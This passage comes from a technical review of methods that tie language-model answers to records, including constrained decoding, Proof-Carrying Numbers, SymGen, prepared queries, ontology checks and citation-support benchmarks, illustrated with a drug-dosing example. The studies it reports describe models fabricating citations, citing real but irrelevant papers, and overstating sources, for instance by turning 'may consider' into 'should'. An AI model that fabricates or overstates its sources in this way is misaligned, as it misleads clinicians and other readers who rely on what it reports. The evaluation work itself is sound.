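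The system calls a claim with several parts falsified only if at least one part is false and no part is undecided. For example, it treats the claim "Drug D is safe with drug E and with drug F" as undecided, because record 3 forbids the combination with E but there is no record about F. Wüst points out that in ordinary logic, one false part makes the whole claim false. The system's rule is a problem because the doctor needs to know about drug E even if nothing is known about F.

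### Why no strict rule can handle the gaps

Better weights would remove some of these faults, but no weighting can make up for missing records. Li and Song (2026) prove this for what they call hard rules in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*. A hard rule keeps or rejects a proposed inference based on the question and the available records. When the records are incomplete, no hard rule can both reject every false inference that lacks support and keep every true inference whose record is missing.

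In their example, a user asks when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. Two records lead to the expected answer: Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants, and the Giants last won in 2014. Suppose the search returns only the first record, and the model proposes 2014.

- In case 1, the Giants did last win in 2014, and the record is merely missing. The rule should keep the inference.
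- In case 2, they last won in some other year. The rule should reject it.

The rule must produce the same result in both cases because the question, the available records and the proposed inference are identical. It is therefore wrong in case 2 if it keeps the inference and wrong in case 1 if it rejects it. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the chance of keeping the inference is still the same in both cases. More computing power doesn't help either, because the available records don't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

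The proof is short and the result arguably obvious, but it is useful because it rules out a whole class of fixes and leaves few alternatives. A hard rule is justified if the relevant records are known to be complete or if the system can consult another source. It is also fine for enforcing a format or a safety policy, where truth isn't at issue. The theorem covers only rules that must keep or reject an inference, so a system may avoid the problem by leaving the inference undecided.

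Li and Song also calculate how many correct answers a hard rule can reject. Suppose the rule rejects an answer unless the search finds every record the answer depends on. If a correct answer depends on three records, and the search finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time, so the rule rejects at least 27% of such answers. Real failures tend to cluster, because a search that misses a drug's name misses every record about that drug.

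Their alternative is to penalise unsupported answers without excluding them. The model starts with a probability p for each candidate answer. Each candidate also has a penalty E, which is low if the records support it, higher if they don't mention it, and higher still if they contradict it. The new probability is

P = p × e^(−λE) / Z

where λ sets how strongly the records count and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all possible adjustments, this one minimises the sum of two costs: the distance from the model's original probabilities (in a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence) and λ times the average penalty. A hard rule is the extreme case in which the penalty for lacking support is infinite.

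Suppose λ is 1 and there are two candidate answers, a supported one with a penalty of 0 and an unsupported one with a penalty of 2. If the model first gave them probabilities of 30% and 70%, the penalty changes these to 76% and 24%. The supported answer is now more likely, but the other remains available in case a further search turns up the missing record.

The drawback is that false answers without support also remain possible, and the model's confidence can outweigh the records. If the model first gave the supported answer 5% and the unsupported one 95%, the unsupported answer still wins with 72%. Grounding was supposed to prevent this reliance on memory. Raising λ to 3 would put the supported answer ahead with about 96%, but a high λ also makes the result more sensitive to mistakes in the records and brings back the faults of the hard rule. Someone has to choose λ and the penalties for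 each knowledge base, and Li and Song report no experiments that show how.

Calibrated scores guarantee a limit on errors for systems that answer only when a score reaches some threshold. A score is calibrated if 95% of the answers that score 0.95 are correct, and so on for other scores. With a threshold of 0.95, at most 5% of such a system's answers will be wrong. Agreement with the records doesn't ensure calibration, so a developer has to check the scores against answers whose truth is already known.

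### When abstention is worth its cost

Abstaining protects the patient only if the alternative is worse. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs c, a wrong answer costs L, and the system's answer has a probability p of being wrong. Answering then costs p × L on average, so the system should abstain whenever

p > c / L

If a wrong dose does 1,000 times as much harm as a check, the system should abstain whenever the risk of error is above 0.1%. For a question about a drug's brand name, where a mistake might do only twice as much harm as a check, it should answer unless it is more likely wrong than right. The harm of a check includes the delay it causes, so abstaining does much more harm in an emergency than in a routine review.

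Farrugia and Dingli describe their 38% rate of undecided verdicts as an intended safety property. They prove that their system never gives a definite verdict on a claim without relevant evidence. This property is sensible, but a system with an empty knowledge base has it too, because it leaves every claim undecided. Wüst objects that without independent verdicts nobody can tell whether the 19 undecided verdicts were appropriate. To judge a system, a buyer needs to know both the share of claims it decides and its error rate on them.

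A 38% rate also creates more work than it suggests, because answers usually contain several claims. If an answer has three claims, each with an independent 38% chance of being undecided, the system settles all three only 24% of the time. The pharmacist would have to check about three answers in four, and might reasonably prefer to look up every dose without the system.

Some abstentions are mistakes, because the records do settle the matter. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether language models can tell when records settle a question and when they don't. In one of their 320 scenarios, a piece of software called Service F has passed its tests but also needs approval before release, and there is no record of approval. The team posed each scenario three times, with the same facts but a different instruction about how to treat missing facts: as unknown,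 as false, or as false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt lists as complete.

The models had the most trouble with the third version. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all the questions correctly, but it was right only 62% of the time when the prompt listed the relevant kind of fact as complete, so that a missing fact should have counted as false. In a variant where the model had to approve, deny or ask for more information, it asked in 22% of the cases where it should have denied. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash also made the opposite mistake. When the facts came from two sources, it treated facts missing from the incomplete one as false in 30% of the relevant cases.

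Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, and none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 99.9% of the questions right and never asked unnecessarily, so a language model can do the task. But the task hardly needs one, because once the claim is in logical form, ordinary software can look up whether the list is complete and apply the rule without error.

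An undecided verdict is more useful when it comes with a reason. Li and Song distinguish between claims that the records contradict, claims that the records merely fail to support, and claims that the knowledge base can't express. An expert has to choose between two good sources that conflict, whereas a second search may find a missing record. Farrugia and Dingli's 12 conditional claims seem to be ones that their present graph can't express. Adding more triples about individual drugs wouldn't settle them, because the graph would first need a way to represent groups of patients.

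The most direct way to reduce abstention is to make a small part of the knowledge base complete. A hospital that stocks 200 drugs has 19,900 possible pairs. With a lot of work, its pharmacists could review each pair and record either an interaction or "reviewed, none known", with a date. The system could then tell the doctor that the pharmacists had reviewed drugs D and F and found no known interaction. It still couldn't promise that the combination is safe, and the next drug the hospital stocked would add 200 pairs to review.

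## Tying the wording of an answer to records

A model can misquote even a complete and correct knowledge base. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, cites an experiment in which a language model received an altered drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Giving the model the right record makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. A system could avoid them by quoting records word for word, but a doctor needs an answer that combines several records. Developers have therefore tried restricting what the model can write, checking its numbers before the reader sees them, and having a program fetch the values from a database.

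### Restricting what the model can write

In constrained decoding, software edits the probabilities of the next token before the model picks one. If P(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the edited probability is

P′(t) = P(t) if a stored fact can continue with t, and 0 otherwise

The software keeps the facts in a prefix tree so that it can find the permitted tokens quickly. Facts that begin the same way share a branch. For example, all the stored facts about the film director Danny Boyle share one branch through the end of his name, then split into separate branches.

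Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025), in *ReFactX*, built such a tree from more than 800 million facts in Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit. One of their examples is the question "When was the director of Slumdog Millionaire born?" The model first writes a plan in ordinary text. When it needs a fact, it writes a command that switches the restriction on, and the restriction ends once the fact is complete. The first fact names Boyle as the director. The second takes shape as follows:

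1. The model has written "Danny Boyle" and is about to name a relation. Its most likely next token is "born", but no stored fact about Boyle continues that way.
2. The tree permits only "date" and "given" (as in "given name"). The software sets every other probability to zero.
3. "Date" is the more likely of the two, so the model writes it and goes on to "date of birth".
4. Without the restriction, the model could now start a wrong year, such as one beginning with 16 or 196. The tree permits only digits that lead to a stored date, so the model writes 1956-10-20.

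The model can therefore choose between stored facts, but it can't invent one. The software also counts the unused facts left on each branch. Once the model has written that Slovakia uses the euro, it can't repeat that fact, but it can still go on to Slovenia.

All this adds little time when the model runs. Generating 4,000 tokens took 304 seconds instead of 300. The tree takes up 95 gigabytes, and models that split text into tokens differently need separate trees. It was built from the Wikidata release of 11 December 2024 and does not include later changes.

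Pozzi and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 on samples of 200 questions from each of three public sets, and on 278 questions about company ownership and control from a European central bank's private data. They report accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and precision (the share of given answers that are correct). Together these figures also show how many answers were wrong. For Meta's Llama 3.3, which also graded the answers, they come to:

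| Question set | Right, with ReFactX | Wrong, with ReFactX | Right, model alone | Wrong, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 81.0% | 5.5% | 56.5% | 35.5% |
| Mintaka | 56.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 16.0% |
| WebQSP | 63.5% | 11.0% | 80.5% | 17.5% |
| Central bank | 42.8% | 42.8% | 18.3% | 61.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model said it didn't know or ran out of space. ReFactX reduced wrong answers on all four sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and the central bank's questions, this was mainly because the model got more questions right. On Mintaka and WebQSP, whose questions the model could mostly answer from memory, it was because the model more often gave no answer, and ReFactX lowered accuracy by a lot. A reviewer accountable for mistakes might well prefer fewer wrong answers even if there are also fewer correct ones, but a student revising for a quiz would not.

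The restriction does not guarantee a correct answer. On the central bank's questions, every fact the model wrote in restricted mode was in the knowledge base, yet half of its answers were wrong. Counting questions were the hardest, and the two largest models got fewer than 10% of them right. To count the companies that a firm controls, the model has to write out every relevant fact and detect when none are left.

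The restriction also doesn't make the model pick a relevant fact. Suppose the hospital stores record 3 as "drug D, must not be taken with, drug E", and the doctor asks about drug F. Once the model has written "drug D, must not be taken with", the tree permits only E, so the model has to complete a true record about the wrong drug. ReFactX instructs the model to say "I don't know" if it finds no useful facts, but nothing enforces this.

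The tree also leaves out Wikidata's qualifiers, details attached to a statement such as the period when it was true. A hospital that built its tree the same way could store the maximum dose of drug D but might lose the condition that halves it.

The model can write anything between the facts, so it could copy records 1 and 2 exactly and still conclude that the patient may take 30 mg. *ReFactX* reports cases where the model used facts to back up an answer it already had from memory. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test of a similar method, which restricts the model to chains of linked triples. With the restriction off, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but far fewer of them came with a chain that exists in the graph and that a reviewer could follow.

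### Checking numbers before the reader sees them

A developer can also let the model word the answer freely and have other software fill in the numbers. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version called SymGen. The model receives data with named fields and writes a field's name wherever it would otherwise write the value. For drug D, it would write "The maximum daily dose is", followed by a reference to the dose field of record 1. A program then replaces the reference with "40 mg". The model can't misquote the dose because it never writes it, and the reader can hover over the number to see where it came from.

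The model can still refer to the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games and judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct. A simple program that searched the data for each number after the text was written found the right field less than half the time, because the same number often appears in many places. In the main tests, up to 4% of the texts included references to fields that didn't exist.

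Solatorio, a data scientist at the World Bank, takes the opposite approach in Proof-Carrying Numbers. Here the model writes the number itself, with a tag that names a record, and a separate program compares the two before anything appears on the screen. The record, which Solatorio calls a claim, has seven parts:

⟨claim ID, indicator, entity, time, v*, u, m⟩

Here v* is the official value, u its unit, and m further information such as the version of the dataset. The paper's example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024:

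⟨clm_7ef6, GDP growth, PHL, 2024, 5.7, %, m⟩

The model's output must contain a claim-bound token made up of the claim ID, the number to display and, optionally, a rule for comparing that number with the record. If the model writes 5.7 and names clm_7ef6, the program finds the record, compares the numbers and marks the figure as verified if it passes. According to the World Bank, readers of its chatbot see a tick beside a verified number and a warning sign beside one that fails the comparison. A number without a token appears unmarked.

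There are four rules for comparing the displayed number v with the official value v*:

| Rule | The number matches if |
|---|---|
| Exact | v = v* |
| Rounded | v and v* are equal after rounding both to d decimal places |
| Alias | v × s = v* for some permitted scale s, such as 1,000 |
| Tolerance | v differs from v* by at most the larger of δ and ρ × \|v*\|, and the text contains a word such as "about" |

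If the absolute margin δ is 0.1 and the relative margin ρ is 5%, the larger margin around 5.7 is 0.285, so "about 5.5%" passes and "about 6%" fails. A policy sets which of the rules are permitted. The World Bank's released code allows a different policy for each claim, so a hospital could require an exact match for doses and accept rounding in its budget figures.

Solatorio proves several properties of the system, including that it is sound and that it fails closed. Soundness means that every number with the verified mark matches some claim under the policy. Failing closed means that a number stays unverified if it has no tag, its tag refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or it fails the comparison. Both follow almost immediately from the design, because the program withholds the mark until it finds a match. The mark is also hard to forge, because the program decides a number's status from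 the comparison and ignores symbols in the text, including any tick the model writes.

These guarantees are only as good as the policy, and the rounding rule is too loose. Solatorio notes that 6 matches 5.7 under rounding to whole numbers, which is reasonable. But the rule rounds both numbers, so anything from 5.5 up to 6.5 matches 5.7, including 6.4. A reader who sees "6.4%" with a tick would assume the decimal had been checked. The proof of soundness still holds because it covers only a match under the policy.

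The exact rule, by contrast, flags numbers that are correctly rounded. In the paper's demonstration, the World Bank's database returned a growth rate of 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the program displayed a warning. A better rule would round only the official value, to as many decimals as the model displays, and then require the two numbers to match. Under this rule, 5.69, 5.7 and 6 would pass, and 6.4 would fail.

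The alias rule is meant to let "5.7 thousand" match 5,700, but its formula doesn't check for the word "thousand", so 5.7 on its own would also match. Solatorio's theorem that a looser policy never removes a mark holds if the looser policy keeps the old rules and adds new ones. But if an application replaces rounding to one decimal with rounding to whole numbers, some marks can disappear. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 both round to 5.5 at one decimal, but they round to 5 and 6 as whole numbers.

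None of the four rules covers the words around the number. Suppose the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% in 2019" and tags the figure with the Philippine claim. The claim contains the country and the year, but the comparison uses only the value, so the figure gets a tick. An attentive reader could find the mistake by opening the details of the claim. In a milder example from the demonstration, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%", although the figure isn't labelled as a projection in the record. For drug D, the 40 in "You can safely give up to 40 mg together with drug E" would also get a tick. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues concede that SymGen has the same weakness.

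The doctor needs the figure 20 mg, which no record contains. If the model writes it without a tag, it appears unmarked, and if the model tags it with record 1, it fails the comparison and gets a warning. A wrong answer such as 30 mg would look the same in either case. The doctor would see a tick next to 40 mg, which is the wrong dose for this patient, but none next to 20 mg, the right one. Solatorio leaves derived values to future work. SymGen can go a little further by letting the model write a small formula, such as half of the dose field, and having the program do the arithmetic. But the model still decides that the dose should be halved.

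The system is useful only if models attach the tokens reliably, and no study seems to have measured whether they do. Solatorio says that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. SymGen's 99.5% measures how many of the references are correct, not how many numbers lack one. The closest evidence is from *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a study of privacy software in which models had to copy tags that stood in for names and other personal details. The models altered 101 of 5,099 tags written in a format similar to the tokens, and 1 of 8,099 simple placeholders in square brackets. But the 101 failures came from only 9 of 127 answers, so the study doesn't conclude that one format is safer. Copying a tag is also easier than deciding which record a number came from.

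The World Bank uses Proof-Carrying Numbers in Data360 Chat, which answers questions about development indicators. According to the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* documentation, other organisations can run the same software with their own data and optionally turn the feature on. Such a chatbot is a nearly ideal setting for the method because users mostly ask for published figures, which the chatbot can often repeat without calculation.

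Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, extend the idea from numbers to words. In a sentence such as "training time grew from 67 to 106 seconds", their software replaces even "grew" with a short program that compares the two values. If the data change so that the time falls, the word changes too. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 74.9% of the phrases in a sample from scientific articles when it was given the wording the program had to produce, and for 57.1% when it wasn't. Its success rate was 97% for largest and smallest values and zero for rankings.

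They also found a good way to detect a correct value taken from the wrong place, by altering the data and checking that the output changes as it should. In one case, the program was supposed to look up the running time of a model called LSTM but read the row for LSTM2. It produced the expected text, and they noticed the mistake only when they altered the data and the output didn't change correctly. Of 300 test runs, 121 had at least one error of this kind, although 42 of those eventually succeeded. A hospital could test its dosing system in the same way, by changing record 1 to 30 mg in a copy of the knowledge base and checking that 15 mg comes out.

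### Having a program fetch the value

The model can also write a request to the database and leave the rest to ordinary software. Such requests, called queries, use a formal language, usually SQL for tables and SPARQL for knowledge graphs. For drug D, the model might write:

SELECT max_daily_dose FROM doses WHERE drug = 'D'

The database returns 40 mg every time until somebody changes the record. A reviewer who reads SQL can also see that the query doesn't mention kidney function and is therefore the wrong one for this patient. When a model reads the records itself, the reviewer has no query to check.

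*ErrorLLM* (2026) notes that strong models now rarely write queries that the database rejects, so the older method of returning the error message to the model applies less and less often. Asking a model to look for mistakes without such a message often spoils correct queries. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 on a database of astronomical observations, *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) found that self-correction repaired all but one of the execution errors other than timeouts. Self-correction didn't repair queries that ran but requested the wrong data, for instance because two columns had similar names.

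Models often write the wrong query because the database doesn't include definitions of its contents. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a set of 100 questions about a retailer's sales. With only the names of the tables and columns, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. The researchers then added a four-kilobyte document of definitions, such as which sales count as revenue and whether "region" means the customer's or the shop's, and all three models answered about 68% correctly. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that sells software for managing such definitions, so they had an interest in this result. The result is still plausible, but nearly a third of the answers were wrong even with the definitions.

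A correct query doesn't guarantee a correct sentence, because the model usually reports the result in its own words. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports from large databases. One of the system's developers examined a small sample of 50 numerical claims from 18 reports. The query was right for 94% of them, and the examiner was unsure about the other 6%. But only 86% of the claims reported the result faithfully, and 10% did not. SymGen prevents this kind of error, since a program could insert the query's result directly into the sentence.

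*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, based on a system that Wu led at Apple from 2021 to 2024. A model may influence which question the system answers but never the value it returns. The model talks with the user until the question is specific enough. Ordinary software then tries to match the question to one of a limited set of question types that people have prepared. If it finds a match, the system states in plain language what it is about to look up and asks the user to confirm. The software builds the query only after the user confirms, and the same question always produces the same query. If there is no match, the system declines to answer and suggests similar questions that it can handle.

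The confirmation is an ordinary sentence, so the user no longer needs to read SQL. A doctor who reads "maximum daily dose of drug D for an adult with normal kidneys" has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. The system also doesn't need to estimate the model's confidence to decide when to refuse, because it cannot express a question outside its list. However, it refuses many reasonable questions. Wu's report leaves out all performance figures, so nobody outside Apple can say how many.

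### Testing queries against an ontology

Software might be able to find faulty queries when users can't read them and self-correction doesn't help much. Knowledge graphs usually come with an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in the graph and how they can be related. For example, an ontology may state that anything with a birth date is a person and that no city is a person. A query for a city's birth date must then be wrong.

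In October 2026, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured how well such checks work. They illustrate the possible outcomes with three questions about Dublin:

- For "When was Dublin founded?", the model asks for Dublin's birth date. The check catches the error, because Dublin is a city.
- For "What is the population of Dublin?", the model writes a correct query. The check flags it anyway, because the ontology's creators never declared the relation "population", although the data use it.
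- For "Who founded Dublin?", the model asks for people born in Dublin. The query breaks no rule, so the check passes a wrong answer.

The main test used UniProt, a large public database of proteins. Seven models each answered 210 questions three times, and 3,383 of their answers contained a query that the software could check. The researchers also inserted faults into correct queries, producing 9,753 queries that returned a different answer. They used 3,630 correct queries to count false alarms.

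They compared the curated ontology that UniProt's experts publish with one that software derived from patterns occurring at least five times in the data, and several that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of the data. For some of the generated ontologies, they replaced the names in the summary with meaningless codes so the model couldn't recall the published ontology. The simplest check used no ontology and flagged any query that returned no results.

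| Check | Models' wrong answers caught | Models' correct answers flagged | Inserted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Generated, real names (three versions) | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 54.5–69.6% | 1.2–29.4% |
| Generated, coded names (three versions) | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55.2–56.4% | 1.2–1.3% |

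The checks appear to work well on inserted faults but do poorly on the mistakes models really make. Most inserted faults give an empty result, so running the query is enough to reveal them. Almost all of the models' own wrong queries returned plausible results, and the curated ontology was hardly better than chance at detecting these. Of the answers it flagged, 17.1% were wrong, compared with 15.5% if answers were flagged at random.

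Detection depended heavily on the type of fault. The curated ontology caught 77% of invented names, but only 3% of cases where one item replaced another of the same type, such as drug F instead of drug D. Another 245 faults changed the meaning of a query without changing its form, for instance by selecting the largest value instead of the smallest. The curated ontology, the data-derived one and the generated ones with coded names caught none of these. One ontology generated from real names caught about a quarter, but it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries.

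Experts write ontologies to describe a subject, not to check queries, so it isn't surprising that their ontologies raise so many false alarms. For example, UniProt's ontology defines one field as decimal, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. In a sample of 32 false alarms, two reviewers agreed that 17 came from undeclared terms. Another 11 came from the closed-world assumption.

Better ontologies would reduce the false alarms but would catch few additional errors. The reviewers examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and most came from queries that followed the wrong relation through the graph or used the wrong filter. Almost none of the 64 would have broken a rule in a perfect ontology. These checks compare the query with the ontology but not with the question, so they can't detect a permissible query that answers a different question.

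A language model that reads both can do better. The researchers had each model judge its own answers, given the question, the query and the results. The models caught 40.3% of the wrong answers but also flagged 16.2% of the correct ones. When they tried again after these flags, they repaired 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 correct ones. When they tried again after the curated ontology's flags, they repaired 28 and spoiled 5. So the judge's flags should probably go to a person rather than back to the model.

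All these rates depend on the questions asked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 95.6% of the study's generated questions, but only 11.8% of 170 human-written questions about UniProt under scoring that required an exact match. On the human-written questions, the judge caught 53.2% of the wrong answers and the curated ontology caught 34.3%. A hospital would learn little from a vendor's test on generated questions and should test the system on questions its doctors actually ask.

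### What each mechanism rules out

If the software works as designed, each mechanism makes one kind of error impossible:

| Mechanism | Impossible | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | An invented record inside a restricted passage | An irrelevant or overlooked record; false text between the records |
| References that a program fills in (SymGen) | A misquoted value wherever the model uses a reference | A reference to the wrong field; a false sentence around the right value |
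| Proof-Carrying Numbers | A tick on a number that matches no record under the policy | A policy that is too loose; the wrong record; a false sentence; correct numbers without a tick |
| Query written by the model | A query result that isn't in, or calculated from, the database | A query that asks the wrong question; a sentence that misreports the result |
| Prepared query that the user confirms | A query of a type that nobody has prepared | A misunderstanding that the user confirms; a mistake in the prepared query |

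Some of these methods combine well. A program can insert a query's result into the sentence, so the model can't misquote it, and display the query next to the sentence. Constrained decoding would add little here, since the model no longer writes the value.

Most of the mechanisms would not change the answer for the patient who takes drug E. The model can write records 1 and 2 under constraint, get a tick for 40 mg, or run a correct query for the maximum dose, all without retrieving record 3. The prepared query is the exception because people decide in advance what it looks up. A pharmacist could write the dosing query so that it always retrieves the patient's filtration rate and list of medicines, halves the dose when record 2 applies, and returns a refusal when record 3 applies. The model would only have to identify the question as a request for a dose. This works for questions that come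 up every day and that somebody has time to prepare, and a hospital could start with its most dangerous drugs.

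## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A hospital can prepare queries only for questions that somebody has foreseen. For the rest, most systems let the model write prose and attach citations. For such a citation to support a claim, the cited text has to establish all of it. If a claim makes the points c₁ to cₙ, and Q is all the text cited for it, then

Q supports the claim if and only if Q establishes c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ

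A single unsupported point is enough to fail the whole claim.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a system tells the doctor that the maximum daily dose of drug D is 40 mg, or 20 mg for patients with weak kidneys. It cites record 1 and quotes it: "The maximum daily dose of drug D is 40 mg." There are four things to check:

- A citation is present. It is, right after the sentence.
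- The source exists. The knowledge base does have a record 1.
- The quotation is verbatim. Record 1 contains exactly these words.
- The quotation establishes every part of the claim. It doesn't, because it doesn't mention kidneys.

Software can match text to check that a citation is present, that its source exists and that a quotation is worded correctly. Deciding whether the quotation establishes the claim takes judgment, because even an exact quotation can reverse the meaning of its source. For example, Record 3 reads "Do not give drug D together with drug E", so "give drug D together with drug E" is a verbatim quotation from it.

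*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a diabetes chatbot that rejects claims without a citation and requires every threshold it cites to match the guideline character for character. In the paper's demonstration, a clinician asks about a man whose fasting glucose is 130 mg/dL. The chatbot retrieves the recommendation that 100–125 mg/dL indicates prediabetes, then answers that 130 mg/dL, which is above that range, indicates prediabetes.

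Checking that a cited source exists is easy in a frozen knowledge base, where every record has its own identifier. It is harder in the open literature, where a citation to a real source may misspell an author's name or give the wrong year. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a checking procedure that included a language model caught 57 of 73 fabricated citations, but about a fifth of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real.

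### Real papers about the wrong disease

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested the citations that models give from memory. They wrote 36 scenarios about pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. They looked up every citation in PubMed, a database that gives each medical paper a number.

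Without an instruction to cite, none of four models gave a clinically relevant PubMed number. GPT-4.1 gave two, both for papers in unrelated fields, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 89 references in the style of "Wolfe et al., 2016", none of which led to a specific publication. The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every claim:

| Model | Numbers cited | Relevant paper | Unrelated paper | No such paper |
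|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

About 94% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations would pass a check for existence, but most of them are irrelevant to the patient. The models had no search tool, so these figures don't apply to products that look papers up.

The team's own system uses a knowledge graph built from curated references and 4,512 PubMed records. Links in the graph are labeled with the ID numbers of the papers that support them. GPT-4.1 wrote answers from the relevant parts of the graph. All 203 papers it cited were real and in the right field, which isn't surprising, since the model only had to copy ID numbers from its input. "The right field" is also a loose standard, because it included a paper on a disease that weakens the eye muscles. The model cited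 that paper for the prognosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease.

Ahmed and colleagues report 99% agreement between claims and sources, but they count every claim that its source doesn't contradict. They had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstract established the claim in 53% of cases, didn't address it in 46% and contradicted it in 1%. By the definition of support used here, the support rate is 53%. The true rate may be higher, because a paper can contain facts that its abstract leaves out. In one of the two contradictions, the model correctly wrote that Guillain-Barré syndrome reaches its worst point within 2–4 weeks, but cited a review of a related disease that develops over 8 weeks or more.

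Only 37% of the system's claims carried a PubMed number. The researchers count the rest as traceable too, because the system stores the evidence it gave the model for each answer, an average of 181 links from the graph. But their instructions also told the model to add its own clinical expertise, so an uncited claim may come from the model's training and match none of those links.

They also conclude that traceability requires a graph, because a version that retrieved ordinary text from overlapping sources produced no verifiable citations. This doesn't follow, because the model received the text passages without PubMed numbers and had none to copy. When researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave models ordinary text with an identifier on each section, most of the models cited that text for over 90% of their claims.

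### Exact quotations that establish too little

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far of whether cited sources support claims. It uses four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 subsections, GPT-4o mini wrote a factual question, a patient case and a question about counselling a patient, making 222 questions in total. DeepSeek V4 Flash selected relevant sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same selection, so differences in search couldn't affect the comparison. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every clinical claim.

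Software then checked whether every sentence that made a clinical claim had a citation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and small differences in formatting. Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. DeepSeek could use the question to understand whom the claim was about, but not as evidence. The table shows the results for eight of the models as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

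| Model | Cited | Verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
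| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The small models at the bottom often fail to quote at all. Claude Opus 5 quotes almost perfectly, but its quotations usually leave out part of the claim. For instance, it wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to prevent preeclampsia. The quotation covers the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the start at 12 weeks.

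Additions of this kind account for 347 of the 401 claims that Opus 5's quotations didn't fully support. The other 54 overstate the quotation, mostly by making a recommendation stronger, for example by changing "may consider" to "should".

Part of the gap between models comes from how they write. Over half of Opus 5's quoted claims are at least 35 words long, and longer claims have more points to support. But a gap remains among claims under 25 words, where the quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's claims and 81% of GPT-5.4's. The instructions also mattered, because they asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, full support rose to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini and 54.0% for Opus 5. A developer can make this change in a minute, so the figures in the table aren't the limit of what these models can do.

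For the last column, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that each model had read for text that supported the missing points. It found such text for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims where Opus 5 had added something, which raises the total from 37.1% to 85.1%. So Opus 5 seems to have chosen its quotations badly more often than it made things up. A product could run the same search before it shows the answer. The search wouldn't help with the 54 overstated claims, because they are stronger than the source, for example saying "should" where the source says "may consider".

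The 85.1% figure is less certain than the 37.1% figure because software confirmed only that the new quotations were verbatim. Neither a person nor the original judging procedure confirmed that they established the claims. Finding a passage afterwards also doesn't show that the model relied on it when writing the answer.

To validate the judge, two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

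κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

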